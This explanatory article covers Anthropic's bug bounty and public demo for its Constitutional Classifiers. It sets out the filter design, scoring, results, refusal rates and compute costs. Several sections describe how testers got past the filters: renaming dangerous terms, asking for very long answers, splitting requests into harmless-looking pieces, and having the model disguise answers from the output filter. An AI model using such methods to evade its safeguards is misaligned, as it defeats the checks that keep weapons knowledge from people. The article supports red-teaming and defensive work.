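# Anthropic's bug bounty on the prototype Constitutional Classifiers: design, results and costs

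## What did Anthropic ask outsiders to attack, and how many took part?

In February 2025, Anthropic reported that 183 outside testers had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype filter system around its language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It said none of them had found one method that got detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. The prototype was not fit for everyday use because it cost a lot to run and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

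These findings come from a technical paper by Anthropic's safeguards researchers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Constitutional Classifiers*, and from a shorter Anthropic post with the same main title (2025). Anthropic ran the test as a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It used HackerOne, a platform where companies host such programmes. The testers did red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

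### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help in making a biological weapon, but some inputs, called jailbreaks, get the models to answer anyway. Some jailbreaks use a very long prompt, and others only change the style of the request, for instance by capitalising letters at random. When Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* first reported the bounty in August 2024, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, acknowledged that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent".

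A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain, whereas an ordinary jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next. Anyone who has a universal jailbreak can, in effect, use the model without safeguards. The domain in this case was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the knowledge needed to make them.

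Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they have in mind non-experts to whom a model might give something like expert ability. These people need reliable answers because they can't tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one. They also need help with most of the many steps in a complicated process, and at each step they need specific instructions rather than the general knowledge found in a textbook. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, unlike a trick that works on only one question in ten.

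According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the biosecurity specialists it consulted thought that AI models would add to the danger from weapons mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. Anthropic therefore did not try to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent.

The argument seems right for a complete novice but weaker for someone who has most of the skills and is stuck at one point. Anthropic says these processes often have one or more bottleneck steps, and a person who needs help only with the bottleneck could use a much narrower jailbreak. The bounty tested for the kind of jailbreak a novice would need, and its pass mark makes sense only for that purpose.

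### Why Anthropic needed such a defence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of commitments about dangerous capabilities, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) and sets the protections required at each level. In the first version, in force when the bounty opened for applications, Anthropic (2023) committed to delaying the release of new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It would release a model at the third level, ASL-3, only after expert red teamers had tried and failed to extract information useful for causing a catastrophe. Those tests had to cover at least CBRN and cybersecurity.

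A second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It set the relevant threshold at a model able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Once a model reached that threshold, or Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had, the company needed red-teaming results showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to "consistently" extract seriously dangerous information. If it could not show this, it had to restrict the model's release. The policy therefore allowed for occasional leaks but not a dependable way to extract such information, much the same distinction that "universal" makes in the definition of a jailbreak.

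Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the threshold. All of Anthropic's models at the time operated under the lower ASL-2 standard, so the bounty tested protection that this model did not yet need but later ones would. It tested only one of the four layers of protection that Anthropic listed in a non-binding plan in October 2024, the real-time filters on prompts and answers. The other three were controls on who gets access, slower monitoring after the fact, and rapid repair once somebody finds a jailbreak.

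The 2023 and 2024 versions of the policy differ on who should do the attacking. The 2023 version called for many dozens of hours per topic from world-class experts on the threats in question, working with prompt engineers, and expressly ruled out students and generalists. The 2024 version did not specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark. The bounty selected people for skill at jailbreaking and did not require them to know any weapons science, which fits the later wording much better. In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3 protections, it counted the red teaming from this line of research towards the requirement. It has since completely rewritten the policy, in a third version that Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework.

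### How the prototype works

Constitutional Classifiers are filter models that check what goes into and comes out of a language model. A classifier sorts its input into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and the name echoes Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method for training the language model from written principles. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

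The researchers next turn the rules into examples, because a filter can't be trained directly on a list of rules. They prompt a helpful-only model, which has no safety training, to write questions covering every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another prompted model removes any refusals. The researchers then create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, varying the instructions around them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these methods.

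The prototype's training data also included machine-generated attacks and ordinary harmless material. To produce the attacks, the researchers gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attempts, including long ones and ones spread over several turns of conversation. They included the harmless material to train the filters to recognize normal use.

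The prototype's constitution covered dangerous scientific knowledge about weapons of mass destruction in general. The constitution that Sharma and colleagues print in full belongs to a later version of the system and covers only chemical weapons. The prototype's constitution also described harmless content in less detail. The paper's main text describes a list of harmless content that the team later greatly expanded, but an appendix mentions "explicitly including" such a list among the later improvements, which suggests that the prototype may not have had a proper one at all.

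Anthropic trained two filters on this material. The input filter examines everything the user has sent. It is a language model, so the researchers put the user's text in a template that describes the classification task, and the filter completes the template with its verdict. It is meant to block forbidden requests and any attempt to set up a code between user and model. The output filter receives only the answer, so if the user had first told the model to use a harmless word for a nerve agent, the answer would look innocent.

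The output filter works while the guarded model is still writing. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chat services show each one to the user as it appears. After every token the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off there. In training, the filter receives complete answers, each with a label *y* (harmful or harmless), and has to predict that label from every partial version of the text. Training minimises the sum

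λ · L(next token) + Σ L(*y*, *p*)

where *p* is the filter's estimate at a given position and the sum runs over all positions in the answer. The second term is a standard penalty, binary cross-entropy, that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The first is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token; it acts as a stabiliser, and λ sets its weight.

The system cannot undo a decision to stop, so whether an answer is cut off depends on its highest score so far, even if the score later falls. Training on that running maximum from the start proved unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then provides a learning signal. Sharma and colleagues therefore began with the score at each position and shifted gradually to the running maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training. They also gave up some accuracy for speed. In their comparisons,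 a filter that gives its verdict in words, as the input filter does, performed somewhat better on answers too, but it is harder to run token by token.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its usual safety training, sits between the two filters. An attacker has to word a request so that the input filter passes it, the model answers it, and the output filter doesn't block the answer. The researchers compare this to slices of Swiss cheese stacked so that the holes seldom line up.

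Both of the prototype's filters were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, which largely explains why the prototype took so much compute to run. The team put robustness first when choosing the design and thresholds, so the testers faced a system set to block readily. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless conversations, which explains the 44% refusal rate.

### From the announcement to the participants

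Anthropic announced the programme on 8 August 2024. The company already had a private bounty on HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the new one would give participants early access to a protective system that it had not yet deployed. Entry was by invitation. Applications were due by 16 August, and Anthropic promised replies in the autumn. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as CBRN or cybersecurity. Axios noted that, unlike most jailbreaking exercises, the programme would accept only flaws that were repeatable and produced a variety of bad outputs. Sellitto added that developers' earlier bounties had often excluded jailbreaks.

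By the time the two-month programme ran, Anthropic had dropped cybersecurity and the only target was CBRN. The October policy change may be the reason. The 2023 version of the policy required ASL-3 red teaming to cover both cybersecurity and CBRN, while the 2024 version moved cybersecurity to a list of capabilities for further study, with no threshold attached. The meaning of "universal" also narrowed. In August it meant getting past the safeguards "across a wide range of topics", but in the paper it means getting past them across one domain.

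About 800 people applied. They answered questions about their jailbreaking experience, along with open-ended questions, and Anthropic used its Claude 3 Opus model to grade the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest scorers, also considering their experience and availability. It sent 405 invitations in total, including six to people it recruited by other routes.

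The August notice had asked for experienced researchers or people with demonstrated expertise in finding jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues report that the group included academics and professional red-teaming contractors, but also motivated newcomers. Most of those invited said they had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters. Grading for ethics is an understandable precaution when the task is to extract weapons information, but it means the group was chosen to be unlike the people the filters are meant to stop. The researchers acknowledge that their testers represent only a subset of possible adversaries.

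Anthropic described the system's architecture to these testers and gave them access through its API and developer console, so they could automate their attempts.

Of the 405 people invited, 183 (45%) became active participants, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. This threshold is low, so the figure is best taken as the number of people who made some real attempt, whether or not they kept at it.

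### Where "over 3,000 hours" comes from

The researchers worked out each tester's hours afterwards from usage logs, since nobody had timed the testers. They divided the time into intervals of a fixed length and counted each interval in which the tester sent at least one query. They then multiplied the number of counted intervals by the interval length.

The estimate depends on the bucket length. Very short buckets miss the time people spend reading an answer or thinking up the next attempt, while very long ones count a single query as hours of work. To choose a length, Anthropic surveyed testers during the programme, paying $50 per response and telling them that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. Sixty-nine replied. The researchers picked the bucket length that brought the estimates from the logs closest to the hours these testers reported, then applied it to all participants.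 The mean estimate was 4,720 hours.

Sharma and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. They began with a bootstrap, redrawing the 69 responses at random 100,000 times and recalculating the total each time. To check whether intervals made this way were reliable, they split the respondents 1,000 times into groups of 45 and 24, estimated the bucket length from the larger group, and compared the prediction for the smaller group with what its members had reported. The uncorrected intervals were far too narrow, so to be right 90% of the time they had to widen them to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap distribution.

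They also checked whether automated attacks had inflated the count. Excluding queries sent at more than 1.5 times the top speed of the fastest manual tester changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

"Over 3,000" is the bottom of the interval, rounded down. That is statistically cautious, but the interval relies entirely on testers' reports of their own time, including in the check on the group of 24, so it doesn't account for an error that most of them share. The researchers acknowledge that self-reports may have systematically inflated the estimate. If respondents had overstated their hours by a quarter, for example, the corrected mean would be about 3,800 and the bottom of the interval about 2,600.

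The mean estimate of total time comes to about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants, or some three hours a week for two months. The ends of the interval give 18 and 41 hours each. These averages may be slightly too high, since the total covers the whole programme and could include time from invited people who never met the definition of active.

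## How was success scored, and what did the participants obtain?

Anthropic chose ten CBRN questions whose wording revealed nothing dangerous. Anyone who got answers from the guarded model could file a report through HackerOne, including the message identifiers and plain-English versions of any encoded answers. HackerOne's staff had Claude grade the answers. When at least two answers passed, Anthropic looked up the original messages and graded those too, to check that they matched the report.

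Sharma and colleagues scaled the payment for each report with the number of questions answered, up to the advertised $15,000. Anthropic's August notice defined a universal jailbreak as one that gets the model to answer a set number of specific questions, but didn't give the number. Anthropic's February 2025 post gave it as ten out of ten, which is stricter than the "vast majority" in Sharma and colleagues' paper.

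For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed, though they did not see the scores. A real attacker would not have even this feedback and could test a set of instructions only by trying to follow them, but could make more than two attempts.

The programme paid out $95,000, including nearly $3,000 for the survey on working hours. The rest comes to a little under $20 an hour over the estimated 4,720 hours.

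### Rubric scoring

The researchers measured how detailed an answer was by comparing it with the helpful-only model's answers. For each question, they collected five of that model's answers and had a language model list the specific points in each, grouped by topic. They then merged the five lists into one rubric of recurring topics. Their instructions excluded words from the question and most safety advice and general knowledge, so that an answer could not score by restating the question or warning about the danger.

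Suppose the question were how to bake a sourdough loaf. The rubric might have 12 topics: the flour, the ratio of water to flour, feeding the starter, the salt, the length of the first rise, the temperature of the dough, folding, shaping, the final rise, the oven temperature, steam, and how to tell when the loaf is done. An answer earns one point for each topic it covers, and any of several phrasings will do. For example, mentioning either a lidded pot or a tray of hot water would earn the point for steam.

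Suppose also that the helpful-only answers cover nine of the 12 topics on average. Half of nine is 4.5, which rounds up to five, so an answer that covers five topics passes the half-detail threshold. An answer must cover about nine to pass the full-detail threshold. In general, the threshold for payment was α/2, rounded up, where α is the average number of topics in a helpful-only answer.

All points count equally and can come from any part of the process. An answer about making bread that covers flour, water, salt, folding and shaping meets the half-detail threshold, although nobody could bake a loaf from it because it leaves out the baking.

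If the full-detail threshold sits at the average for the helpful-only model's answers, a single answer from that unguarded model would miss it perhaps half the time, because its answers vary around that average. Participants could partly offset this by submitting the best of many attempts. But Sharma and colleagues do not say how many of the ten questions the helpful-only model would pass at full detail, so it is hard to tell how far a score of five falls short of that model's score.

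### Results

Anthropic received 113 reports. It excluded 17 as not applicable, nine because they attacked the wrong domain, and two because they had been resubmitted, leaving 85 for analysis. No report contained answers to all ten questions at half detail, though nine reports contained answers to more than six. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Because an attacker can use different tricks on different questions, the researchers also combined each participant's reports. No participant's combined reports contained full-detail answers to more than six questions.

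Whether the nine best reports came close to a universal jailbreak depends on the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the successor system, uses similar rubric scoring and calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions (75%). If both tests judged individual answers by the same standard, a bounty report with eight out of ten answers would meet that threshold and one with seven would narrowly miss it.

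The questions also differed greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports got a half-detail answer to the easiest question, but only four did for the hardest. Because a universal jailbreak had to answer all ten questions, at most four of the 85 reports could have counted as one. With a slightly easier list, the headline result might have been different. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that real attackers would need answered, but they do not print their full list, so outsiders can't judge how well the ten meet that standard. They also acknowledge that a test with preset questions in a chat setting does not establish how the filters would perform in other uses.

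### The report that got through a deployment error

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found a mistake in how it had connected the output filter to the model. After the filter flagged an answer as harmful, the system could still send the participant up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words of English. Anthropic attributed the result to this error and did not count it as a universal jailbreak.

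That is fair if the question is whether the filters can recognise harmful content. An engineer can correct a faulty connection quickly, and the mistake is little evidence against the method. But participants attacked a whole system, as a real attacker would, and an attacker doesn't care which part failed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers should test the deployment as well as the filters. Three months later, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as "legitimate vulnerabilities". By that standard, the guarded system may have failed once, even though the filters did not.

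Sharma and colleagues also do not say how long the error lasted, whether any other report benefited from it, or what happened to this report afterwards. Anthropic may have put it among the 17 that it marked as not applicable, or rescored it without the leaked text and kept it among the 85.

### Exploiting the scoring

The researchers read the highest-scoring reports and concluded that most had scored well by exploiting the rubric more than by beating the filters. Participants replaced the dangerous terms in a question with harmless or vaguer ones, and they asked for very long answers. In the bread example, somebody who asks for an exhaustive guide to baking with yeast gets an answer that covers flour, salt, shaping, oven temperatures and steam. That answer earns five points and passes, even though it contains no recipe for sourdough.

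The paper gives two real cases, both scored on a 12-point rubric with a pass mark of five. Answers from a helpful-only model averaged 9.2. One participant combined the answers to four separate prompts and scored exactly five, although two of the four answers contributed nothing. Another scored eight with a single long answer to a question that never named the dangerous substance. That is not far below the helpful-only average, so the scoring could be generous well above the pass mark too.

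In the bounty, Anthropic did not use a grading step that might have caught such answers. In its later automated tests, a language model finally checked whether the text answered the original question. The researchers found that separating this check from the counting of points reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful.

No successful report used the established universal jailbreaks, which work on unfiltered models while keeping the harmful request explicit. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the scoring was easier to exploit than the filters. This seems plausible, but they base the claim on their own reading of the reports and do not say how many of the nine best ones it covers. Someone who replaces a word in the request can also swap it back when reading the answer. How much that helps depends on how well the general method applies to the dangerous case, which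 a novice would struggle to judge.

Other research suggests that a passing score can overstate the practical help an attacker gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of jailbreak scoring do not establish that an automated score measures actual harm. A score can overstate help partly because jailbreaks can make a model less accurate. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), one attack cut a model's accuracy on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark by more than 80%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. This protection may not last. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss shrinks as models become more capable, and it advises developers not to rely on it.

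Anthropic also asked 24 novices, who had scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology, to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the safeguarded model did no better than the group with only internet search, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. The trial is weak evidence because it had only eight people in each group and tested a single jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that the result holds for all jailbreaks.

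However, participants earned the money for a question at half detail and had no financial reason to improve the answer after that. Sharma and colleagues accept that participants might have found stronger attacks with better incentives. The public demo in February 2025 supports this. It also let people move on once they had a passing score, and on six of its eight questions the average successful answer scored within 0.2 points of the pass mark. The bounty's full-detail results, five for a single report and six for a participant, therefore show what people reached when half detail was enough for payment.

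Anthropic has since raised the top payment to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The safeguards report describes payments from $1,500 to $26,000, with more for better answers. In that report, Anthropic calculates that a skilled person who needs 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour.

### Replaying the attacks

To see how much each layer of the defence contributed, the researchers ran a random 10% of the programme's queries on four versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer passed at half detail.

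| System | Share of sampled attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The helpful-only model, which had no safety training, answered only 16% of the attacks. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters. The model answered the altered questions, so its answers matched few of the topics in the rubrics for the original ones. A random sample of queries presumably also contains many probes and false starts that nobody expected to work.

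Of the 16% of attacks that could have worked, the complete system let through about one in 32. Anthropic later replayed only the bounty attacks that could draw a half-detail answer, and the system that had withstood the bounty blocked 93.1% of them, letting through about one in 14.

Participants wrote these prompts with the filters in mind. Against a model with only safety training, they would have written different prompts and probably succeeded far more than 14% of the time, so the replay may understate how much the filters add. Also, at a success rate of 0.5% per query, or one in 200, a patient person can still collect some answers, which is consistent with the dozens of reports that passed on at least one question.

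### What zero successes can show

If every hour of work had the same small, independent chance *r* of producing a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4,720*r*). This falls to 5% when 4,720*r* is about 3, so at 95% confidence the rate is at most 3/4,720, or about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours.

At the lower end of Anthropic's estimate, 3,242 hours, the bound rises to one universal jailbreak per 1,080 hours. If the report that benefited from the deployment error counts as a success, the mean estimate gives a bound of about one per 1,000 hours. Even the original bound allows a fairly high rate. At one per 1,570 hours, forty people working full time could expect to find a universal jailbreak in about a week.

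The hours were not equivalent or independent, because participants differed in skill and each person's later hours built on their earlier ones. The average active participant spent about 26 hours. Anthropic estimates that the four people who answered all eight questions in the public demo, which tested a later system, each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. If a universal jailbreak takes that much persistence, a few people working for 100 hours each test a system harder than many people who give up after ten, even when the total is the same. The bound describes an average hour from a group like this one and can't be assumed to hold for a small, determined team.

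### The 50-step model of harm

Sharma and colleagues also tried to use the results to estimate the reduction in real danger. They imagine a weapons process with 50 independent, equally hard steps, all of which must succeed. They assume an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% of the time with an answer that has half the detail, and 5% of the time with anything less detailed.

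Without filters the attacker always gets full detail, so the chance of completing the process is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. For the guarded model, the researchers start from their best participant and assume full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the other 40%. The chance of success per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and 0.77^50 is about 2 in a million. Dividing the first result by the second gives a reduction of about 36,000 times.

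The researchers sampled from the model and published a median reduction of about 100,000 times. Using a median probably explains part of the difference. In a typical simulated run, 20 of the 50 steps get only half detail, and the reduction is (0.95/0.5)^20, or about 376,000. A few lucky runs with fewer such steps have much better odds and pull the average reduction down to 36,000. The published number lies between these two values, and the differences hardly matter for such a rough model.

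The 60% corresponds to the six questions that the best participant answered in full detail. The 40% implies that the same person would answer the other four in at least half detail. The researchers don't say whether they were being cautious or whether this participant did pass all ten questions at half detail across several reports.

Most of the 36,000-fold reduction comes from assumptions that the bounty didn't test. If a half-detail answer were enough to complete a step 80% of the time rather than 50%, the chance of completing each step would be 0.89 and the reduction would be about 26-fold. If an attacker could instead make one more independent attempt at each failed step, they would complete the process about 88% of the time without filters and 6.6% with them, a reduction of about 13-fold. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people can recover from errors by asking further questions,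 and they call the model illustrative.

The number of steps matters just as much, because the filters' effect compounds with each one. The filters lower the chance of success from 95% to 77% for somebody who needs help with only one step, and by a factor of about eight for a ten-step process.

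## What did the protection cost, and did it last when the cost was cut?

The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues count these refusals as false positives, meaning harmless requests blocked by mistake, and list the impractically high rate among the limitations of the test.

### How a threshold trades attacks for false alarms

Suppose a filter with an adjustable threshold sees 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless conversations. At a threshold of 0.9, it might stop 70 of the attacks and 20 of the harmless conversations. At 0.3, it might stop 97 attacks and 2,500 harmless conversations, and at zero it stops everything. Lowering the threshold makes the filter more robust but no better at telling attacks from harmless conversations.

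The bounty is weak evidence about a system that people could use, because a system that refused every request would also have passed. The prototype did let participants get partial results. But most Claude.ai traffic presumably has little to do with weapons science, so if the prototype refused 44% of that traffic, it probably refused a much larger share of questions about chemistry and biology, where the participants had to work.

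For the later chemical-weapons version, the researchers first set limits on false alarms, then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two filters and kept the pair that stopped the most attacks within those limits. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the system could refuse at most 5% of single questions and raise the refusal rate on longer conversations by at most half a percentage point. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, it could raise the rate by at most five percentage points.

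Anthropic also improved the filters by using more training data, more ways of rewriting it, and the expanded list of harmless topics. In one experiment, training on examples from that list raised robustness by over 40%, because a filter that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking too many harmless requests.

### Three systems and their refusal rates

| System | Forbidden content | Model behind the filters | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
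|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 44% |
| Retrained CBRN version | CBRN weapons | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons only | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |

Refusals fell about 25-fold, from 44% of traffic with the prototype to 1.74% with the retrained CBRN version, which still refuses about one in every 57 requests. These rates are comparable because both versions enforce the same constitution and both figures are shares of all traffic. The 116-fold difference between the prototype's 44% and the chemical-weapons version's 0.38% is not a like-for-like comparison. The chemical-weapons version screens for a much narrower range of content, so it has fewer occasions to raise a false alarm, and its 0.38% is an increase over the refusals the model already makes by itself.

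The retrained version also did better than the prototype when the researchers replayed a sample of the bounty's attacks. This was an easy test because participants had tailored those attacks to the prototype's weak points, and nobody had searched the new filters for any.

The 0.38-point rise amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise is not statistically significant. But adding a filter can only add refusals, so if Anthropic measured both rates on the same conversations and answers, the filters caused those 19 refusals and the true rise is above zero. A simple count-based interval for the true rise is then about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

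The filters would also have blocked a working chemist far more often than the average over all traffic suggests. The chemical-weapons version raised false alarms on 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and on 1.50% of the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark. In 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude alone refused 3.6% and the filters blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the refusals.

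Sharma and colleagues expect larger filters to solve this, because false alarms on hard chemistry generally fell as the filter got larger. They may be right, but larger filters cost more to run, and the team had just moved to a smaller model to save money.

### The cost in computing

Anthropic published no compute overhead for the prototype, but it reported 23.7% for the chemical-weapons version and explained the method well enough for anyone to repeat the calculation with other prices.

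The method uses the prices that Anthropic charges its customers per token as a stand-in for computing cost. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607. The input filter reads the whole input and writes a one-token verdict, while the output filter reads the answer and writes nothing. If *a* is the price of an input token and *b* the price of an output token, the overhead is

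(19,323 · *a*(filter) + *b*(filter) + 607 · *a*(filter)) / (19,323 · *a*(model) + 607 · *b*(model))

Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the average exchange costs about 6.7 cents without filters. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* lists Haiku at $0.80 and $4, so two Haiku filters add about 1.6 cents, or 23.8%, which is almost exactly the published figure. Haiku's price had only just dropped from $1 and $5, according to Willison's *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*, and at the earlier price the overhead would have been about 30%.

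With Sonnet prices for the filters as well, the same calculation gives an overhead of about 6 cents, or 89%, for the prototype. This is an estimate from list prices, not a figure Anthropic has released. By this estimate, the prototype nearly doubled the cost of each exchange, and switching to Haiku removed almost three-quarters of the overhead.

Nearly all of that cost comes from the input filter, which has to process everything the guarded model processes, so the result depends heavily on conversation length. For a short exchange of 500 tokens each way, Sonnet filters would add about 34% and Haiku filters about 9%. The method also leaves out the money a system saves when its input filter stops a request before it reaches the model. That saving would be considerable for a system that refuses 44% of its traffic, though such a high refusal rate is itself a drawback.

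### Did the cheaper filters hold?

The researchers had reason to expect some loss, because their own experiments showed that smaller filters are less robust when everything else stays the same. They hoped better training would make up the difference. To check, they generated 10,000 attack prompts about chemical weapons by combining known tricks with new ones. These prompts worked 86% of the time against Claude with only its safety training and 4.4% of the time against the chemical-weapons version. No single trick got answers to all ten test questions.

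The researchers also checked whether the output filter stopped harmful answers soon enough. In 117 cases, a little over 1% of the attempts, the part shown before the filter stopped the answer was already harmful.

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, however, people can adapt to the filters. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a later system that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the attack for some other questions. Anthropic announced no prizes until the third day, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

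Anthropic estimates that the 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours, but many were presumably just curious.

The difference between the demo's one universal jailbreak and the bounty's none is statistically weak. If the prototype had been exactly as easy to break as the demo system, with universal jailbreaks turning up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, the bounty's 4,720 hours of testing would still have found none with probability e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%. Counting the demo's borderline case as a second success lowers this to about 8%, which is only suggestive.

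The demo's conditions also differed from the bounty's, mostly in the attackers' favour. Demo participants faced eight questions instead of ten, and all eight came from one field. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer passed, whereas the bounty mostly allowed one retry. Anthropic also left the demo's filters unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have repaired any weakness it spotted. So neither the demo nor the bounty can show whether the looser thresholds weakened the protection.

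### The cheaper system in later bounties

In May 2025 Anthropic opened another invitation-only bounty on HackerOne, for an updated version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers from the first programme took part from the start, and newcomers could apply. The bounty ran until 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, reported results from this kind of testing in January 2026. The work started from a two-filter system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably the same system as in the May bounty. The input filter was built from Haiku and the output filter from a still smaller model, and the system covered all CBRN weapons. Participants sent it 695,000 queries and found 13 serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least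 six of eight questions at half detail. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and participants reported that these took 27 hours to find on average.

The best evidence that the protection did not fully last is that four attacks on the cheaper system answered every question at half detail, which no report on the prototype had done. The attackers did have two fewer questions to answer. It is harder to say how much the cheaper filters contributed, because the rewards were also higher and some of the attackers had experience from an earlier programme. But the cheaper system refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so it had far less room to refuse requests that were merely suspicious than a system that refuses 44%.

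The attacks that worked mostly exploited the separation between the two filters. Attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or had the model disguise its answer, which the output filter checked without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with one "exchange" filter that checks the question and answer together. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, they first used a filter that needs little compute to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better filter. They then replaced the screening filter with one that needs even less compute.

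| System | Compute cost (two filters = 100) | Refusals on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Screening in two stages changes the tradeoff between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. The first stage can have a low threshold, much as the prototype did, because flagged exchanges go to a second check instead of being refused immediately. In the final system, the first stage flags about 5.5% of traffic, and only about one in a hundred flagged exchanges are refused.

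The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the guarded model. At each token it computes

*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

where *ψ* is the list of numbers that the model has produced internally at that point, *W* and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. The model has to compute *ψ* anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. In an example based on Google's open model Gemma 3, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word would not set it off. When the probe flags an exchange, a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it, and the system decides on a weighted average of the two scores.

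Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The earlier 23.7% was a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a cheaper model, so some of the drop comes from the change of guarded model. In the table's comparison with the two-filter system, which avoids this problem, the final system costs about one twenty-eighth as much. The refusal rate fell steeply, from 0.38 points to 0.05%, but the two-filter system in the table had already reached 0.073%. The probe, however, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

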